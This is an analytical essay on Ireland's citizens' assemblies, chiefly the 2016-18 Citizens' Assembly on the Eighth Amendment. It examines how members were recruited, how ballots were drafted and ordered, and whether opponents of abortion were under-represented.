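# Citizens' assemblies as independent human review of contested moral questions

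## What a citizens' assembly is and what it would mean for one to review a moral claim

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen members of the public who meet over several weekends to hear evidence on a political question, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Governments have convened assemblies on electoral reform, climate policy and constitutional change. Ireland's are among the best known because bodies of this kind considered same-sex marriage and abortion before the referendums on them in 2015 and 2018.

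Moral questions are unusually difficult for citizens' assemblies. Suppose a philosopher, a campaign or an AI system makes a persuasive case for changing a moral rule, so that the law would permit what it now forbids, or the other way round. Engineers can test the strength of a bridge by loading it, but there is no agreed test for whether a foetus has the same claim to life as a child, and many of the people who know the arguments best took a side long ago. A society in that position might reasonably want a judgement from people with no stake in the matter, provided that they hear the full case and the replies to it.

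The Irish assembly that considered abortion ran into this difficulty when it chose its speakers. Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired it, told a committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2017), that she had chosen speakers for their expertise and impartiality, except on ethics. She could look for neutral experts on law and medicine, but on the moral status of the foetus the members heard two opposed ethicists, and nobody told them which was right. The Citizens' Assembly's *Summary of material presented to the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) lists the two as Helen Watt, for the pro-life side, and Bobbie Farsides, for the pro-choice side.

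### Mini-publics and the ideas behind them

The general name for such groups is *mini-public*. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) defines a mini-public by random selection of participants, informed deliberation on a specific topic, and a public judgement with recommendations at the end. A *citizens' assembly* is the large version, usually with 50 to 200 people. A *citizens' jury* works in the same way with 12 to 30. The term mini-public usually also covers the *deliberative poll*, although it fits the definition less well because it ends without a joint recommendation. The organisers instead survey participants before and after discussion and report how opinion has changed. Spada and Peixoto put the median size of a mini-public at 40 participants in a dataset from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Ireland's abortion assembly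 had 99.

Random selection often involves more than a plain lottery. Organisers may use *stratified selection*, in which they first set quotas (for sex, age, region and social class, in the Irish case) and then recruit people at random within them, so that the group resembles the population on those traits.

The idea goes back to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) wrote that decisions about nuclear weapons, genetic research or hospital costs need specialised knowledge that most citizens lack. This gives fresh appeal to democracy's old rival, guardianship, in which those who know better rule. He argued that better leaders would not solve this problem, because they do nothing to make ordinary citizens more competent. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens,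 who would deliberate on one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. They could hold hearings and commission research, with scholars to advise them, and a separate minipopulus could decide which issues to consider in this way. Spada and Peixoto, who quote the passage, trace the idea to a 1970 book by Dahl.

Ireland's version was much more modest, with a tenth as many members as Dahl's and an agenda set by parliament. It spent nine and a half days on abortion, according to *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018).

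James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, started from a similar worry. In *Nation in a Room*, he takes up a charge that critics of democracy have made since Plato, that the people are neither informed nor reflective enough to rule. An ordinary opinion poll doesn't answer this charge, because most of the people it surveys have hardly thought about the matter. Fishkin proposed taking a random sample, giving it good information and time to talk, and treating its later opinions as an estimate of what the whole public would think under the same conditions. An election can show that an ordinary poll was wrong, but nobody can check a deliberative poll's estimate so directly, because no country will ever put its whole population through the briefings and discussions. Both proposals concern how a public could judge competently, but neither settles whether competent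 judgement brings people nearer to the right answer on a moral question.

### The Irish bodies, 2011 to 2018

Academics who wanted the Irish government to adopt citizens' assemblies set up an organisation called We the Citizens, with money from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies, and ran a pilot assembly to persuade policymakers that deliberation worked. Good Authority's *The Irish vote for marriage equality started at a constitutional convention* describes the pilot as the template for what followed. The three scholars who wrote it had served on the team that supported the resulting convention. They also wrote the 2018 account of the convention's successor, under a grant that the successor's secretariat co-funded. They are careful and report failures as well as successes, but much of the record comes from people close to the project.

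The main dates, most of them from Participedia's *Irish Constitutional Convention (2012-2014)* (2013) and Participedia's *Irish Citizens’ Assembly*, two entries in a public database of participation exercises, run as follows:

- June 2011: We the Citizens holds its pilot assembly.
- 1 December 2012: the Convention on the Constitution ("the Convention") meets for the first time.
- 14 April 2013: the Convention announces that 79% of its members favour a constitutional change to allow same-sex marriage.
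- 22 May 2015: voters approve same-sex marriage in a referendum.
- July 2016: both Houses of the Oireachtas vote to set up the Citizens' Assembly ("the Assembly"), which first meets on 15 October.
- 26 November 2016 to 23 April 2017: the Assembly spends five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, the 1983 clause of the constitution that protected the right to life of the unborn and in effect banned abortion.
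- 25 May 2018: voters remove the Eighth Amendment in a referendum.

Ireland has kept going since then. The Citizens' Assembly website lists later bodies on gender equality, biodiversity loss and drug use.

People often confuse the Convention with the Assembly. Spada and Peixoto count "Ireland (2012)" among the well-known national citizens' assemblies. Harris (2018), in *Bridging representative and direct democracy*, calls the 2015 vote the first time that a citizens' assembly's recommendation passed a national referendum, although her next paragraph lists the Convention's members as 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians from parties across the island, and a chair. Because about a third of the members were politicians, the Convention's 79% vote for same-sex marriage cannot be treated as the verdict of ordinary people alone.

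The politicians may also have helped the result afterwards. The Good Authority article credits their presence with much of the cross-party support that same-sex marriage later enjoyed. The government left politicians out when abortion came up, and Farrell and colleagues think this was probably because many of them preferred to avoid the subject. Of the two cases, only abortion shows how randomly selected citizens handled a hard moral question without politicians among them.

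### One weekend in March 2017

The Assembly's fourth weekend on abortion, 4 and 5 March 2017, is a good example because it included nearly every kind of session the organisers used. The timings come from the Citizens' Assembly's *Agenda* (2017), which marks each item as public or private. The public sessions went out live on the internet.

Members received briefing papers some days ahead, and the papers' authors presented them on the Saturday morning. Two lawyers spoke for fifteen minutes each, one on what the Eighth Amendment meant for medical and parental decisions and one on the constitutional rights of the unborn. The members then talked at their tables for 35 minutes with the cameras off before questioning the speakers in public for half an hour. A third lawyer explained the consequences of keeping, repealing or amending the clause, and the members again talked at their tables before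 asking questions.

Each table had seven or eight members, a facilitator and a note-taker, and all tables used the same prompts. The Citizens' Assembly's *Detailed Conversation Starters* (2023), the facilitators' instructions for the first weekend, told them to hear from everyone and to collect the table's three main questions, in case members felt too nervous to speak in the public session. A shy member's question could therefore reach a witness if it was one of the three. Some prompts checked members' understanding, such as whether they knew when a termination was lawful in Ireland. The prompts became more demanding after an introductory talk on ethical reasoning, which left abortion out. Members were then asked how to deal with reasonable people who differ on ethical matters. They were also asked to recall an ethical decision of their own and say how they would justify it to someone who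 disagreed.

After lunch on the Saturday, the members moved from legal talks to personal accounts. Laffoy (2017) had told them in *Opening Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy* that the legal talks would end the "facts based" part of the programme and that "opinion and advocacy" would follow. They listened to recorded interviews with six women whom the Eighth Amendment had directly affected. Members had asked for such accounts. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Feedback on Member Brainstorming in First Weekend*, one table wanted them "from both sides" and also complained of too little discussion of the unborn child. Each recording had a ten-minute slot, followed by five minutes of private reflection. The agenda lists no questions at this point. The day closed with 35 minutes at the tables and a ten-minute written exercise that members did alone.

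On Sunday, seventeen advocacy organisations, from Doctors for Life Ireland to Amnesty International and the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference, had ten minutes each to present. Questions to them took another 170 minutes, as long as the presentations. The agenda shows no table discussion that day. The session ended with fifteen minutes, starting at four o'clock, for members to write down privately what they thought the eventual ballot should cover.

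The Saturday fits the common picture of an assembly, in which members hear the evidence, discuss it and then decide, much better than the Sunday does. On the Sunday, members heard the most partisan material of the programme with no scheduled time to examine it in small groups. Their next formal table discussions came seven weeks later, when they had a draft ballot in front of them. They had good opportunities to question the advocates, but fewer to find out what other members thought of the answers.

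### Four senses of "independent"

Anyone who proposes an assembly as an independent reviewer of a moral claim has to say what it would be independent of. There are at least four things it could be independent of, and an assembly can be largely independent of one but not of another.

One kind of independence is *independence from the commissioning government*. Ireland's Pro Life Campaign called the Assembly a farce. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly rejects claims of ‘pre-determined outcome’* reports the Assembly's reply that the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, had established it, not the government. This was formally correct but a fairly weak defence, because the governing party's manifesto had promised an assembly, the government appointed the chair, and, as Participedia notes, the prime minister's department provided both the money and the secretariat. The government therefore had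 several opportunities to influence the process, though none of this proves that anyone steered the members, who voted in secret and could recommend what they liked.

*Independence from advocates* is the sense closest to "no stake in the case". The polling company that recruited the members turned away anyone who belonged to an advocacy group on the Assembly's topics, and every recruit confirmed that they had no such role and did not intend to take one up. The Citizens' Assembly's *Recruitment of the 99 Citizen Members and Substitutes of the Citizens’ Assembly* gives as the reason that interest groups would have their say as presenters. The Citizens' Assembly's *About the 2016* page sets out a rule that any person or organisation that contacted a member to influence their views forfeited its part in the proceedings. Members therefore heard advocacy in public, with the other side present.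 The question still touched them personally, since about half were women and many must have had convictions about abortion since childhood. "No stake" can only mean that, unlike the Convention's 33 politicians, they had no campaign to win and no office to defend.

*Independence of members from one another* is harder to define, because deliberation is supposed to let people influence each other. The organisers tried to keep that influence from turning into pressure. Recruiters could not enrol friends or relatives together. The seating changed every weekend, and IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium* (2018) describes the facilitated tables as a way to stop anyone from feeling dominated. Members also wrote their reflections alone. In surveys after each weekend, most members told Farrell and colleagues that they felt free to speak, though their answers were less clear on whether some people dominated the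 discussion.

Even if all the members are polite to each other, their discussions create a statistical problem. Spada and Peixoto point out that survey respondents never meet, so each answer is a separate piece of evidence about the population. In a mini-public, members' answers stop being separate evidence once they start to talk. If 64 out of 100 members vote for something after five weekends together, that differs from 64 strangers reaching the same view separately, because some members may have been swayed by a persuasive person at their table.

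The last kind is *independence from the source of the argument* under review. A body can be free of government and lobbyist influence and still learn everything it knows about an argument from the people who made it. During the March weekend, the anti-abortion group Family & Life objected that the Assembly had earlier heard from Gilda Sedgh, of the Guttmacher Institute in New York, and Patricia Lohr, medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, an abortion provider. The group believed these witnesses spoke for an "abortion industry". In the transcript printed in the Citizens' Assembly's *Fourth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment*, Laffoy replied that both had come in a personal, professional capacity, and that members had asked for international statistics and for a British doctor who could explain the procedure.

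That is a reasonable explanation of why the two were there, since members could hardly have learned how British clinics treat Irish women from someone who had never worked in one. But the objection was about who the witnesses worked for, and inviting them in a personal capacity did not change that. The Assembly's protection against a one-sided source was to bring in other sources and let members question all of them. This protection depends on the sources being independent, so it would be much weaker if the same AI system that produced an argument had also drafted the briefing papers and the case for the other side.

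## Who sets the question and writes the ballot

Parliament chose the Assembly's subject, and a small group of lawyers, doctors and officials then drafted the questions the members voted on. Members could question the experts and the advocates. They could also ask for changes to the drafts, and they won several. The two results people usually quote, 87% against keeping the abortion clause as it stood and 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons, are easy to misread without the ballot papers.

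### How the two subjects reached the agenda

The Convention's list of subjects came out of a coalition deal. Fine Gael, a centre-right party, and Labour formed a government after the 2011 election and had to merge their manifestos quickly. Fine Gael had promised a citizens' assembly on electoral reform, while Labour wanted a convention to review the whole constitution. According to *Bringing people into the heart of constitutional design* (Farrell, Harris and Suiter, 2018), the negotiators decided to "park" matters they could not easily settle by handing them to a future convention. The resulting list of eight topics included same-sex marriage, the length of the president's term and the voting age. On this account, the negotiators did not choose same-sex marriage for its suitability to deliberation.

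Abortion was not among the eight. According to *‘Changed Utterly’* (2022), a feminist critique of the Assembly, the prime minister, Enda Kenny of Fine Gael, left it for later. He then set up the Assembly to appease public dissatisfaction with the restrictions and to respond to international pressure, after cases had reached human rights bodies abroad. His new government's programme had also promised such a body. Opinion polls alone probably don't explain the timing, because earlier governments had generally overlooked them when dealing with abortion. This account draws on public documents, press reports and other scholars' work, so it can't settle how much each motive mattered to Kenny. An assembly would also have let ministers start the process without first committing to an outcome, which must have been attractive when many politicians preferred to avoid the subject.

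Laffoy told the Oireachtas committee that the Eighth Amendment was the first topic in parliament's resolution. Assembly members could recommend whatever they liked about it, but the subject was a clause of the constitution. A government could instead have asked how the state should treat women with unwanted pregnancies, and the assembly's weekend meetings might then have covered housing and childcare as well as constitutional law.

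Some of these wider concerns still reached Laffoy's report. After the last vote, members wrote further suggestions on a form, and she took five recommendations from it, including better sex education and equal access to obstetric care. Members had also mentioned decriminalising abortion, which was not among the five.

### The Assembly's four ballots

The Secretariat collated the suggestions members had written down in March. Laffoy drafted the ballot papers with the Secretariat and the Expert Advisory Group, whose lawyers and obstetricians she consulted weekly. A steering group of members commented at two meetings. She guessed that the drafting had taken perhaps 15 hours (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

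Members received the draft before Easter and voted on 22 and 23 April 2017. For each ballot, Laffoy explained the wording, and members discussed it privately at their tables before questioning the advisers in public. Members settled the text by a show of hands and then voted in secret. The organisers skipped the table discussion only for Ballot 1, which they thought was simple enough.

The ballots referred to "Article 40.3.3", the part of the constitution that contained the Eighth Amendment and two later sentences on freedom to travel and to obtain information. The table's branching rules come from the draft papers, which the Citizens' Assembly (2023) later put online, and its results come from the Citizens' Assembly (2017) record of the weekend and from the transcript.

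| Ballot | Choice before the members | Result | Members' changes to the draft | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retain the article in full, or not | 12 to retain, 79 not to | None | A majority to retain would have ended the voting |
| 2 | Repeal it and put nothing in its place, or replace or amend it | 39 for repeal, 50 to replace or amend, 2 with no opinion | None | Repeal led to Ballot 4A, replacement to Ballot 3 |
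| 3 | A new provision that leaves the matter to parliament, or one that deals with it in the constitution | 51 for parliament, 38 for the constitution, 3 with no opinion | Added the rights of the pregnant woman to both options | Parliament led to Ballot 4B, the constitution to Ballot 4C |
| 4B | For each possible reason for an abortion: never, up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or no opinion | A majority for every reason, including 64% for abortion without restriction | Added several reasons | Last ballot |

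The 87% comes from Ballot 1. On the final paper, as the Citizens' Assembly published it, members had to say whether they wanted Article 40.3.3 "retained in full or not retained in full". Anyone who wanted to alter a single phrase had reason to choose "not retained in full", as did anyone who wanted stronger protection for the unborn. Laffoy told members before Ballot 2 that either of its options could lead to a more liberal or a stricter law. The 87% therefore measures how many members were unhappy with the existing text, whichever way they wanted to change it.

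The 64% comes from one row of Ballot 4B, on which members recommended the reasons, "if any, for which termination of pregnancy should be lawful in Ireland". In the draft, the last row was "Available on request (i.e. no restriction as to reasons)". Members at one table thought "on request" sounded flippant, and one of the lawyers, Rachael Walsh, suggested dropping it and keeping the rest. Hot Press' *Citizen's Assembly Delivers Verdict on 8th* (2017) quotes the recommendation as "no restriction as to reasons". The Assembly's summary uses the shorter "without restriction", which is easy to misunderstand because nearly all supporters wanted a time limit.

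The counting rule matters here too. Laffoy (2017), in *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 4B*, told members that votes for 12 weeks, 22 weeks and no limit would be added together and compared with votes for "never for this reason", and that members with no opinion would not be counted. Of the 64% who supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, 48% chose 12 weeks, 44% chose 22 weeks and 8% wanted no time limit. As shares of everyone who expressed a view, these are roughly 31%, 28% and 5%, so each option alone had less support than "never", at 36%.

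"Never" was the most popular single answer, so the Assembly would have come out against abortion on this ground if the organisers had declared the answer with the most votes the winner. That would have been a bad rule, because it would have split the supporters of legal abortion three ways and left their opponents together. The 12-week limit was also a stable compromise. If the members who answered "never" would prefer an early limit to a late one, 12 weeks would have beaten 22 weeks or no limit by about two to one.

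Members changed Ballot 4B more than any other ballot. The draft listed eight reasons for abortion, including a "serious risk" to the woman's physical health and a "serious risk" to her mental health. The Journal reported that members added questions about "risk" without the word "serious", and about socio-economic reasons. They also added rows that combined physical and mental health. Support for abortion because of a risk to physical health was 93% with the word "serious" and 79% without it. For mental health, the figures were 90% and 78%. If members had accepted the draft, parliament would not have learned that nearly four in five would accept the lower threshold. Abortion for socio-economic reasons received 72% support, eight points more than abortion with no reason required.

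One member had wondered why the ballot had no 18-week column. The clinical advisers had chosen 12 weeks because most women know by then that they are pregnant and can usually end the pregnancy with medication, and 22 weeks because a foetus might be born alive after that. These were sensible medical reasons, but the published results have only those two limits, so a member who favoured 18 weeks had to pick one they thought too early or too late.

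The order of the ballots affected the final list of reasons for allowing abortion less than the complicated ballot paper suggests. In draft, Ballots 4A, 4B and 4C all contained the same eight reasons, so members would have voted on reasons such as rape whatever the results of Ballots 2 and 3. Those two ballots settled where the new rule would stand in law, and only Ballot 1 could have prevented the vote on reasons.

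The sequence of ballots still confused people. Hot Press read Saturday's vote to replace or amend the article as a decision to retain it, "albeit altered", and then called Sunday's result a remarkable turnaround. One member reported through a facilitator being "so confused I don't know how to get there through the remaining ballots".

### The Convention's ballot on same-sex marriage

The Convention used a simpler method, voting on everything at once. The first question on its ballot paper was "Should the Constitution be changed to allow for civil marriage for same sex couples?" The Convention on the Constitution's *Amending the Constitution to provide for same-sex marriage* (2013) gives the result as 79 for yes, 19 for no and 1 with no opinion. The yes figure is the 79% that people usually quote.

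The next question was what form the amendment should take if the Convention voted for change. A permissive amendment, under which the state "may" enact laws for same-sex marriage, would have let parliament do nothing, and it received 17 votes. A directive amendment, under which the state "shall" enact them, received 78, and one member had no opinion. The third question was whether the state should also pass laws on the parentage, guardianship and upbringing of children if marriage changed. On this, 81 members voted yes, 12 voted no and 2 had no opinion.

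Only 79 members voted for an amendment, but 95 chose a form for it, so some opponents must have helped design a change they did not want. Because both questions were on a single paper, they did this without knowing whether their side had lost. The Assembly's members, by contrast, knew each result before the next ballot.

The issues on the ballot paper followed the opening legal presentation quite closely. Gerard Durcan, a senior barrister, had set out three matters that a change would raise. The ballot covered two of them, whether the wording should be permissive or directive and the arrangements for children. It left out the third, whether to treat marriages made in Ireland and abroad in the same way. Members also discussed religious freedom and freedom of expression, including the position of faith schools, but did not vote on either. According to the Convention's report, members considered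 several alternative ballot papers at length and decided to keep to matters directly connected with their terms of reference.

They had little time for this, as the review of the draft began at 10 a.m. on the Sunday and the programme listed voting at 11:45. The Journal reported during the meeting that the wording had taken up much of the morning.

### Steering a result with true statements

An organiser can steer an assembly towards a particular result without lying to anyone. The choice of subject rules out some answers, and the list of options rules out more. The order of the votes can also change the winner, even if every member's preferences stay the same.

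Suppose nine people review a law that bans some practice. They can keep the ban, allow exceptions, or permit the practice generally, and they rank the three outcomes as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three traditionalists | Keep the ban | Exceptions | General permission |
| Three moderates | Exceptions | General permission | Keep the ban |
| Three purists | General permission | Keep the ban | Exceptions |

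The purists think that exceptions would be arbitrary, and they would sooner live with a clear ban.

Say the organiser first holds a vote on whether to change the law. The moderates and the purists both rank a change first, so change wins by six to three. The group then chooses between exceptions and general permission. The traditionalists join the moderates, and exceptions win by six to three.

In the reverse order, the group first decides what form a change would take, and exceptions again beat general permission by six to three. It then chooses between those exceptions and the ban. This time the purists side with the traditionalists, and the group keeps the ban by six to three.

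Both orders look fair, and in both, everyone votes according to their own ranking of the options in front of them. The results differ because of the purists. In the first order, they vote for change before they know which change they will get, and they end up with the outcome they like least. If they had foreseen this, they could have voted to keep the ban at the start.

The Assembly used the first order, so members voted on whether to keep the article before they knew what would replace it. Before any voting, the Assembly's secretary, Sharon Finegan, went through all the ballots with members and told them they needed to understand the implications of each vote. She could explain what each result would lead to, but members still could not know how the others would vote.

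The order is unlikely to have decided Ballot 1. To survive a final vote against the Assembly's whole package of recommendations, the old article would have needed the support of at least 34 of the 79 members who had rejected it. Yet even the least-supported item on the list, abortion without restriction as to reasons, had a clear majority.

Ballot 2 was much closer, and members complained about the briefing for it. If six of the 50 members who voted to replace or amend the article had voted for repeal instead, repeal would have won. Shortly before the vote, Laffoy had reminded members of a paper by Brian Murray, a senior barrister, on what might follow a simple repeal. The courts might leave abortion entirely to parliament, revive rights of the unborn that judges had suggested before 1983, or find that a woman's right to autonomy prevailed. Murray thought the first outcome was the most likely,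 but Laffoy stressed that nobody could be certain.

After the result, a member named Fionnuala told the room that 13 members had asked her to raise their concern that the briefing had put too much weight on this uncertainty and had offered no other opinion. She read out a different view by the legal scholar Mairead Enright. A member named Frank replied angrily that the members were intelligent people and that it was "a farce" to claim anyone had misled them. Another objected to lobbying among the members. Laffoy went back to her notes and refused to hold the vote again.

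The transcript supports her account of what she had told them. She had named all three possibilities and passed on Murray's opinion that parliament would probably be free to legislate as it chose. But the complaint was about emphasis, and showing that her words were accurate does not answer it. Nobody can tell from a secret ballot whether six members would have voted differently after hearing Enright's view as well, or after a break. If they had, the Assembly would have recommended plain repeal, and the members would still have gone on to the same list of reasons in Ballot 4A.

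An organiser can also influence the result by choosing the default. On Ballot 1, the default was the existing article, and a majority for keeping it would have stopped the process. Parliament's resolution gave the Chair a casting vote in a tie. She never had to use it, but it would have let a government appointee decide a deadlocked moral question.

Time may matter more than either. Abortion was first given four weekends and ended up with five, or nine and a half days. According to a Citizens' Assembly briefing note (2023), the remaining topics would return to the Convention's format, with presentations and discussion on Saturday and the ballot on Sunday morning. One of those topics was fixed-term parliaments, which the Citizens' Assembly's *The Manner in which Referenda are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018) covers together with the rules for referendums. On that timetable, members will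 find it much harder to spot what a draft has left out. Even after five weekends, some members lost patience during the argument over Ballot 3. One complained that they were getting bogged down in commas, and another proposed simply voting on the original draft.

### Could members rewrite the question?

Critics have made a broader complaint about how the organisers presented the subject. *‘Changed Utterly’* argues that the Assembly treated abortion as a two-sided controversy when it could have treated it as part of healthcare. Pairs of advocates, one for reform and one against, reinforced this. Opponents of abortion would no doubt reply that calling it healthcare already takes a side. There may be no neutral way to describe such a question, but whoever writes the programme still has to choose a description.

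Critics say the organisers produced a *framing effect*, a change in judgement caused by presenting the same question or evidence differently. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same evidence with differently worded programmes or ballots. Neither Irish body did this, so the critics can show that the organisers chose a frame but not how many votes it changed.

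Defenders of the process answer that members can rewrite the question, and the Convention gives them good examples. When it began, the columnist Fintan O'Toole dismissed it as "a public chat about subjects selected in advance by the Government". The government asked the Convention's first full meeting whether to lower the voting age to 17. Members voted for 16, which many of the advocacy groups had proposed. They also recommended giving citizens a role in nominating presidential candidates, which nobody had put to them. Farrell and colleagues count 40 recommendations from an original list of eight topics. On same-sex marriage, though, members kept to the terms of reference and left religious freedom off the ballot paper.

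Two amendments to the Assembly's Ballot 3 show the extent of this power. In the draft, both options mentioned termination of pregnancy and "any rights of the unborn". Speaking for her table, Fionnuala found it worrying that the mother's rights were missing and proposed adding them to both options. Speaking for herself, she added that the options would "funnel us into voting on abortion", although the article did not use that word and affected more than abortion. The advisers supported the new wording, members preferred it to the original on a show of hands, and the ballot paper included "any rights of the pregnant woman".

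A member at another table wanted to delete "any rights of the unborn" from the option that left the matter to parliament, fearing that the phrase would bring back the clause they had just voted to remove. Oran Doyle, one of the constitutional lawyers, thought the deletion would have the opposite effect, because a court might then find those rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to limit parliament. Another member pointed out that changing only one option would make the comparison unequal. These were good objections, and members might well have rejected the amendment in a vote. Doyle had told them that afternoon that the wording was for the Assembly to decide, but Laffoy saw "very considerable difficulty" with the deletion and declined to put it to a vote.

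## Who is selected and who declines

Laffoy told the Oireachtas committee that the recruiters had delivered a representative sample of modern society, as far as anyone could with 99 people. She was largely right about sex, age, social class and region, for which the recruiters had quotas. But they had no quota for opinion on abortion, and the Assembly probably started with too few people who wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment.

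### From the doorstep to the first meeting

The polling company RED C recruited the members in September and October 2016, and nobody could volunteer. According to the Citizens' Assembly's note on the method, the company divided the country into 15 areas and picked small electoral districts within them from the census list. In each district, an interviewer chose a starting address at random and then called at every nth house. If several people were at home, the interviewer used a random rule to choose whom to invite.

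Each interviewer also had a quota sheet. Of the 99 places, 51 were for women and 48 for men. Ten were for people under 25, 32 for people aged 55 or over, 28 for Dubliners and six for farmers. The interviewers recruited 99 substitutes at the same time, to similar quotas.

Recruits received a booklet listing the Citizens' Assembly's five topics, with the Eighth Amendment first. The Assembly asked for up to ten weekends over a year and offered travel, meals and a hotel room but no pay. The organisers acknowledged in their note on the method that these terms might favour people with an unusually strong civic interest.

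RED C's call centre then rang each recruit. Following a script, callers asked how the interviewer had first approached the recruit, and whether the recruit or their family worked in journalism or market research or sat in parliament. They also screened again for campaigners, whom the Assembly excluded, though people who had only expressed a view could stay, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page. The callers recorded each recruit's age and the occupation of the household's main earner, but did not ask for their views on abortion.

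The regional quotas covered only four large regions, so counties within a region could go unrepresented. In *Statistical analysis of the formation of the Citizens' Assembly*, Benson and Friel (2016), two statisticians at University College Dublin, pointed out that ten of the 26 counties had no member. Kerry, with about 113,000 voters, had none, while Clare, with about 84,000, had seven. Benson and Friel grouped the counties into 22 areas, six of which had no member, and simulated a million assemblies by drawing 99 names at random from the whole electorate. About one in 6,500 of the simulated assemblies left six or more areas without a member.

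This doesn't show that anyone cheated, because RED C never claimed to draw names that way. It chose districts first and then recruited several people in each, so some counties were always likely to have no members. The members therefore came in clusters, and neighbours often resemble each other in ways that quotas don't cover.

### Why quotas do not settle opinion

Suppose an interviewer needs nine men over 55, in a place where such men are evenly divided on abortion. He calls on 60 of them, 30 from each side. If one in five supporters of legal abortion accepts and one in ten opponents does, he recruits six supporters and three opponents. He has met his quota for age and sex, but supporters outnumber opponents two to one in a group drawn from an evenly divided population.

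The same thing can happen in every category on the sheet. Extra quotas help only if they cover traits that correlate with the opinion in question. The Assembly had no quota for education, although the Convention had used one, and none for churchgoing, which was closely related to how people voted in the 2018 referendum. Even with both quotas, the devout graduates who agreed to take part might have differed from those who refused.

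### The members' opinions at the third weekend

The academics who surveyed the members had to agree their questions with the Chair and the Secretariat, who did not let them ask about abortion until the third weekend, in February 2017. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) compares the answers from that Saturday morning with a national telephone poll taken about a month later.

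| | Members | National poll |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the constitutional position on abortion remain as it is? | How would you vote in a referendum to repeal the Eighth Amendment? |
| For change | 55 (62%) | 389 (38%) |
| Against change | 8 (9%) | 235 (23%) |
| Undecided or no answer | 26 (29%) | 405 (39%) |
| Total | 89 | 1,029 |

The paper reports that 88 members responded, but its three counts add up to 89. This is probably because 25 members chose the middle answer, one left the question blank, and the authors counted the blank as undecided.

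The reported 62% support for repeal among the public is not comparable with the 62% among members, because the public figure leaves out people who didn't know or wouldn't say and the members' figure includes them. Among people who took a side, 38% of the public opposed change, compared with 13% of members.

Random selection alone would rarely produce so few opponents. If 23% of the population were opposed, a random draw of 89 people would contain about 20 opponents on average. The chance of drawing exactly *k* opponents is C(89, *k*) × 0.23^*k* × 0.77^(89−*k*), where C(89, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 89. Adding up the chances for *k* from 0 to 8 gives about 0.0005, so about one draw in 2,000 would contain eight or fewer opponents.

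That figure overstates how unlikely it was to draw so few opponents. The members were not a simple random draw, and clustering makes unusual results more common. If the 89 members were equivalent to only about 60 independent ones, a share of opponents this low would turn up once in a few hundred draws. The poll could also be wrong, but even if it had overstated opposition by five points, eight or fewer opponents would still turn up only about once in 70 draws.

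The wording is a bigger problem. As on Ballot 1, members who wanted only a slight change, or a stricter law, could count as being for change, yet they might well have told the pollster that they would vote against repeal. Farrell and colleagues checked the members' answers against other questions on abortion and concluded that their measure identified a conservative position well. Some of the gap may still come from the wording, and some from the method. People may answer a stranger on the telephone differently from a form, and 16% of those polled refused to say how they would vote.

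By February most members had already attended two weekends of talks, so their answers may partly reflect what they had heard.

One comparison avoids the problems of wording and timing. From the first weekend, the researchers were allowed to ask members whether the constitution "in its current form should be changed", and the national poll asked the public the same question. On the first Saturday, 5% of members disagreed, compared with 22% of the public, which suggests that the shortage of opponents existed from the start. But 53% of members and 52% of the public agreed, so on this question the Assembly started with about the same share of supporters of change as the country. It had more people in the middle, 41% compared with 26%.

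The question was about the constitution in general, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on abortion. In the national poll, among those who took a side on repeal but did not want the constitution changed, about a third said they would vote for repeal. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that opponents of change were scarce, but weaker evidence for the paper's hypothesis that the Assembly had an "inbuilt majority" for abortion reform. The paper describes that hypothesis as only partially confirmed.

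### Why opponents may have stayed away

Farrell and colleagues think conservatives excluded themselves. They draw on the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence", the idea that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet. Recruits knew that abortion was on the agenda, and Irish media coverage of the Eighth Amendment rose sharply in October 2016, while interviewers were still recruiting door to door. Someone who opposed abortion and felt the country was moving the other way may not have wanted to spend five weekends arguing about it with strangers.

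If self-selection alone explained the difference between the members' survey and the poll, opponents would have had to accept about a third as often as everyone else. That disparity is large but not absurd, given how demanding participation was.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as speculation and has no data on the people who declined. Another possible explanation is that liberals are keener on deliberative events whatever the topic, as earlier studies cited in the paper found. The ban on campaigners could also have had an effect if one side had more of them. And some opponents may have declined because they thought, like the Pro Life Campaign, that the government had decided the outcome in advance.

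Asking everyone one question on the doorstep, before inviting them, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The answers would also have shown the organisers the imbalance in time to correct it.

### What the missing opponents could have changed

Farrell and colleagues argue that the skew did not fully detract from the Assembly's representativeness, because conservative members, expert witnesses and advocacy groups all put the conservative case. This is a fair point about the public sessions, but it is weaker for the private table discussions. With eight opponents among 89 people, random seating at tables of seven or eight would leave about half the tables without an opponent. With 20 opponents, about one table in seven would have none. Because the seating changed every weekend, most members would have met an opponent eventually, but on any given day many heard the case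 against abortion only from speakers on the platform.

We can get a rough upper limit on the effect on the votes by assuming that opponents had held 23% of the seats instead of 9%, that each extra opponent had replaced a supporter of legal abortion, and that none of them had changed their minds. The 87% against keeping the article in full would then drop to about 73%, still a very large majority. The 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons would drop to about 50%.

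The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the displaced members would have been undecided and some of the new ones might have been persuaded. The skew is very unlikely to have produced the recommendation to change the constitution, but it could have affected the recommendation that most surprised commentators.

### Turnover and the seven improper recruits

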